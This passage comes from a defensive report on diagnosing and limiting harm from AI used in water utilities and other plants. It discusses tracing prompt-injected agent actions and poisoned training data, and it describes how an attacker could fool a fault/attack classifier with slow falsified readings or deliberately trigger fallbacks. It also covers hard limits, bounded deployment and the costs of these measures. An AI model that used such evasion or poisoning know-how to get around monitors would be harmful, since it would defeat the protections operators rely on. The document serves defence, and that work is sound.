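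Most of this work concerns agents that fail at ordinary tasks without interference. *AgentTracer* (2026) addresses deliberate interference by matching an agent's tool calls to an attacker's apparent intention and tracing them back to the point where the malicious text entered. It reports accurate results on logs its authors built from existing sets of test attacks. For now, a utility should treat an automated diagnosis as a suggestion about where to look first.

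### Tracing poisoned records

If the evidence points to the model, the engineers can look for the training records that caused the bad behavior. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method that starts from one known wrong output. It groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters, then discards groups whose removal does not weaken the attack, until only the responsible records remain. Across six kinds of poisoning in image recognition and malware detection, the paper reports that more than 98 percent of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and that it found more than 96 percent of the poisoned records. At those rates, a search for 250 poisoned records among the utility's 70,000 would find about 240 of them and wrongly flag about 5 others.

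*UTrace* (2024) extends the idea to organizations that train a shared model without showing each other their data. It traces poisoned data to the organization that contributed it. This would suit utilities that train a common pump model on their combined readings.

Tracing shows which records changed the model, but not whether someone entered them by mistake or on purpose. It also requires the supplier to share the training data, and it finds nothing if a dishonest supplier altered the model's parameters directly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating such results as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause, particularly for large models, where the methods are often approximate.

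### Classifying anomalies as faults or attacks

Software that labels an anomaly in a plant as a fault or an attack would shorten the procedure. Researchers chose the attacks in the two experiments described earlier that combined physical measurements with network or computer records. That is a reasonable first test, but it does not show how well the software would work against an attacker who studies it and changes tactics.

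A harder test would let the attacker see each verdict and try again. The attacker might learn, for example, that the classifier treats a slow decline as wear, and then falsify a pressure reading so that it falls by 0.1 bar a day. The theoretical limits on detection mean no classifier can do well against an attacker who imitates faults closely enough in all the data the classifier uses. A classifier is therefore most useful for deciding which anomalies a person should examine first, and a verdict of "fault" should not end the search for an intruder.

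### Designs that limit harm whatever the cause

Participants in the RAND exercise looked for actions that would make sense under every explanation. A plant can build in such actions before anything goes wrong.

A utility can let data leave the control network without letting anything return by the same route. CISA recommends one-way transfers through a staging area that the operator can audit. A data diode, which sends light through a fiber in only one direction, enforces this in hardware, so an attacker with a stolen password cannot reverse the flow. But the pump AI is useful only if its advice comes back, and its model needs updates. The utility could have the operator type in each recommendation, or build a separate channel that accepts only a single number between 3 and 7. It could test updates on an isolated machine, then bring them in by a slower route.

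Hard limits outside the AI are probably the most valuable protection for the old mains. The 7 bar limit in the controllers works equally well whether a bad recommendation comes from a corroded connector, a poisoned model or an intruder. A limit on how fast the pressure may change would prevent some harmful sequences of individually permissible settings, and a minimum tank level would keep water in reserve for fires. These limits must run on equipment that the AI's account cannot access. The Triton attackers targeted safety controllers, so even a separate limit needs protection from the rest of the network.

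Human approval adds less protection if operators accept nearly everything, and more if they have something to compare the advice with. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. The control room could display flow and tank level beside each recommendation. The utility could also run drills by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation that the controllers are set to ignore.

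Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment" for AI agents. It limits the agent's permissions, requires human approval, puts an intermediary between the agent and its tools, and lets the operator undo the agent's changes. The operator can restore a setting such as an alarm limit, but cannot undo physical damage such as a burst pipe.

The utility needs a fallback when the AI is off. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and to include ways to bypass the AI in their emergency plans. The old rule for the pumps might have been to start filling the tank when it is 40 percent full and stop at 90 percent. This rule doesn't account for the price of electricity, but it needs only a level sensor. If the fallback relied on the same pressure sensor as the AI, one false reading could disable both, a common-mode failure.

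A fallback also needs people who remember how to use it, and CISA warns that relying on AI can erode manual skills. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), which followed four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that US policy on AI security should make operational resilience a central aim. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include measures to strengthen resilience during disruptions.

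Running without AI is easier than full manual operation, because the ordinary automation still works. But if an intruder may have reached the controllers too, the utility may be able to trust only manual operation. Recognizing an attack can take months, as it did at Petro Rabigh, so a utility that can run by hand for only a few days may have to restart the suspect equipment before anyone knows what went wrong.

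### Costs of the precautions

Storing a small model's inputs costs little. If the pump AI takes 100 readings of 8 bytes each every fifteen minutes, a complete record of its inputs comes to about 28 megabytes a year. An agent that calls its language model 1,000 times a day, with 400 kilobytes of text each time, produces about 146 gigabytes a year. Most utilities could afford to store that too, but it would be much harder to search.

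Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. An assistant's logs contain employees' questions and emails, and a demand model that learns from smart meters may reveal when people are at home. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes redacting incident reports while keeping fuller records for investigators. Those records are worth stealing, and an intruder who can edit them can mislead investigators. The log store, the monitors and the staging area all add to the attack surface, so a small utility may be safer keeping only the few records it can protect instead of a complete archive.

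During fallback, the utility also loses the savings it bought the AI for. Suppose the AI cuts a daily electricity bill of $1,000 by a tenth. Two months without it would cost about $6,000, probably much less than one burst main. A grid operator that depends on AI forecasts to balance supply and demand could lose far more, and switching the AI off might itself be dangerous.

False alarms can also trigger the fallback. The pump AI makes about 35,000 recommendations a year, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 would trigger it about 35 times a year. CISA warns that mistaken alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators. An attacker who learns what triggers the fallback can also set it off at will, perhaps with one false reading, without defeating any other protection. The utility could require two independent sensors to agree before it switches the AI off, but it would then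 react more slowly when a single sensor gives a true warning.

The harm an attacker can do by triggering a fallback depends on what the fallback does. At the utility, an attacker who forces the pumps back to the old tank rule raises the electricity bill. At Petro Rabigh, the first emergency shutdown stopped the refinery for a week, so an attacker who could trigger one at will could use it to halt production. Where a process allows it, a fallback that keeps a reduced service running gives an attacker less to gain than one that stops everything.

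Armed forces can't always choose such a fallback. If a drone's target recognition switches off whenever its pictures look abnormal, an opponent can disable it with a cheap jammer, but if it stays on, the same jammer may make it mistake a bus for a launcher. A drone searching for launchers can hold its fire and send the pictures to an analyst once the link returns. But a missile defense battery that stops firing because its data look suspicious leaves the people it protects exposed, and an opponent may have corrupted the data for that purpose.
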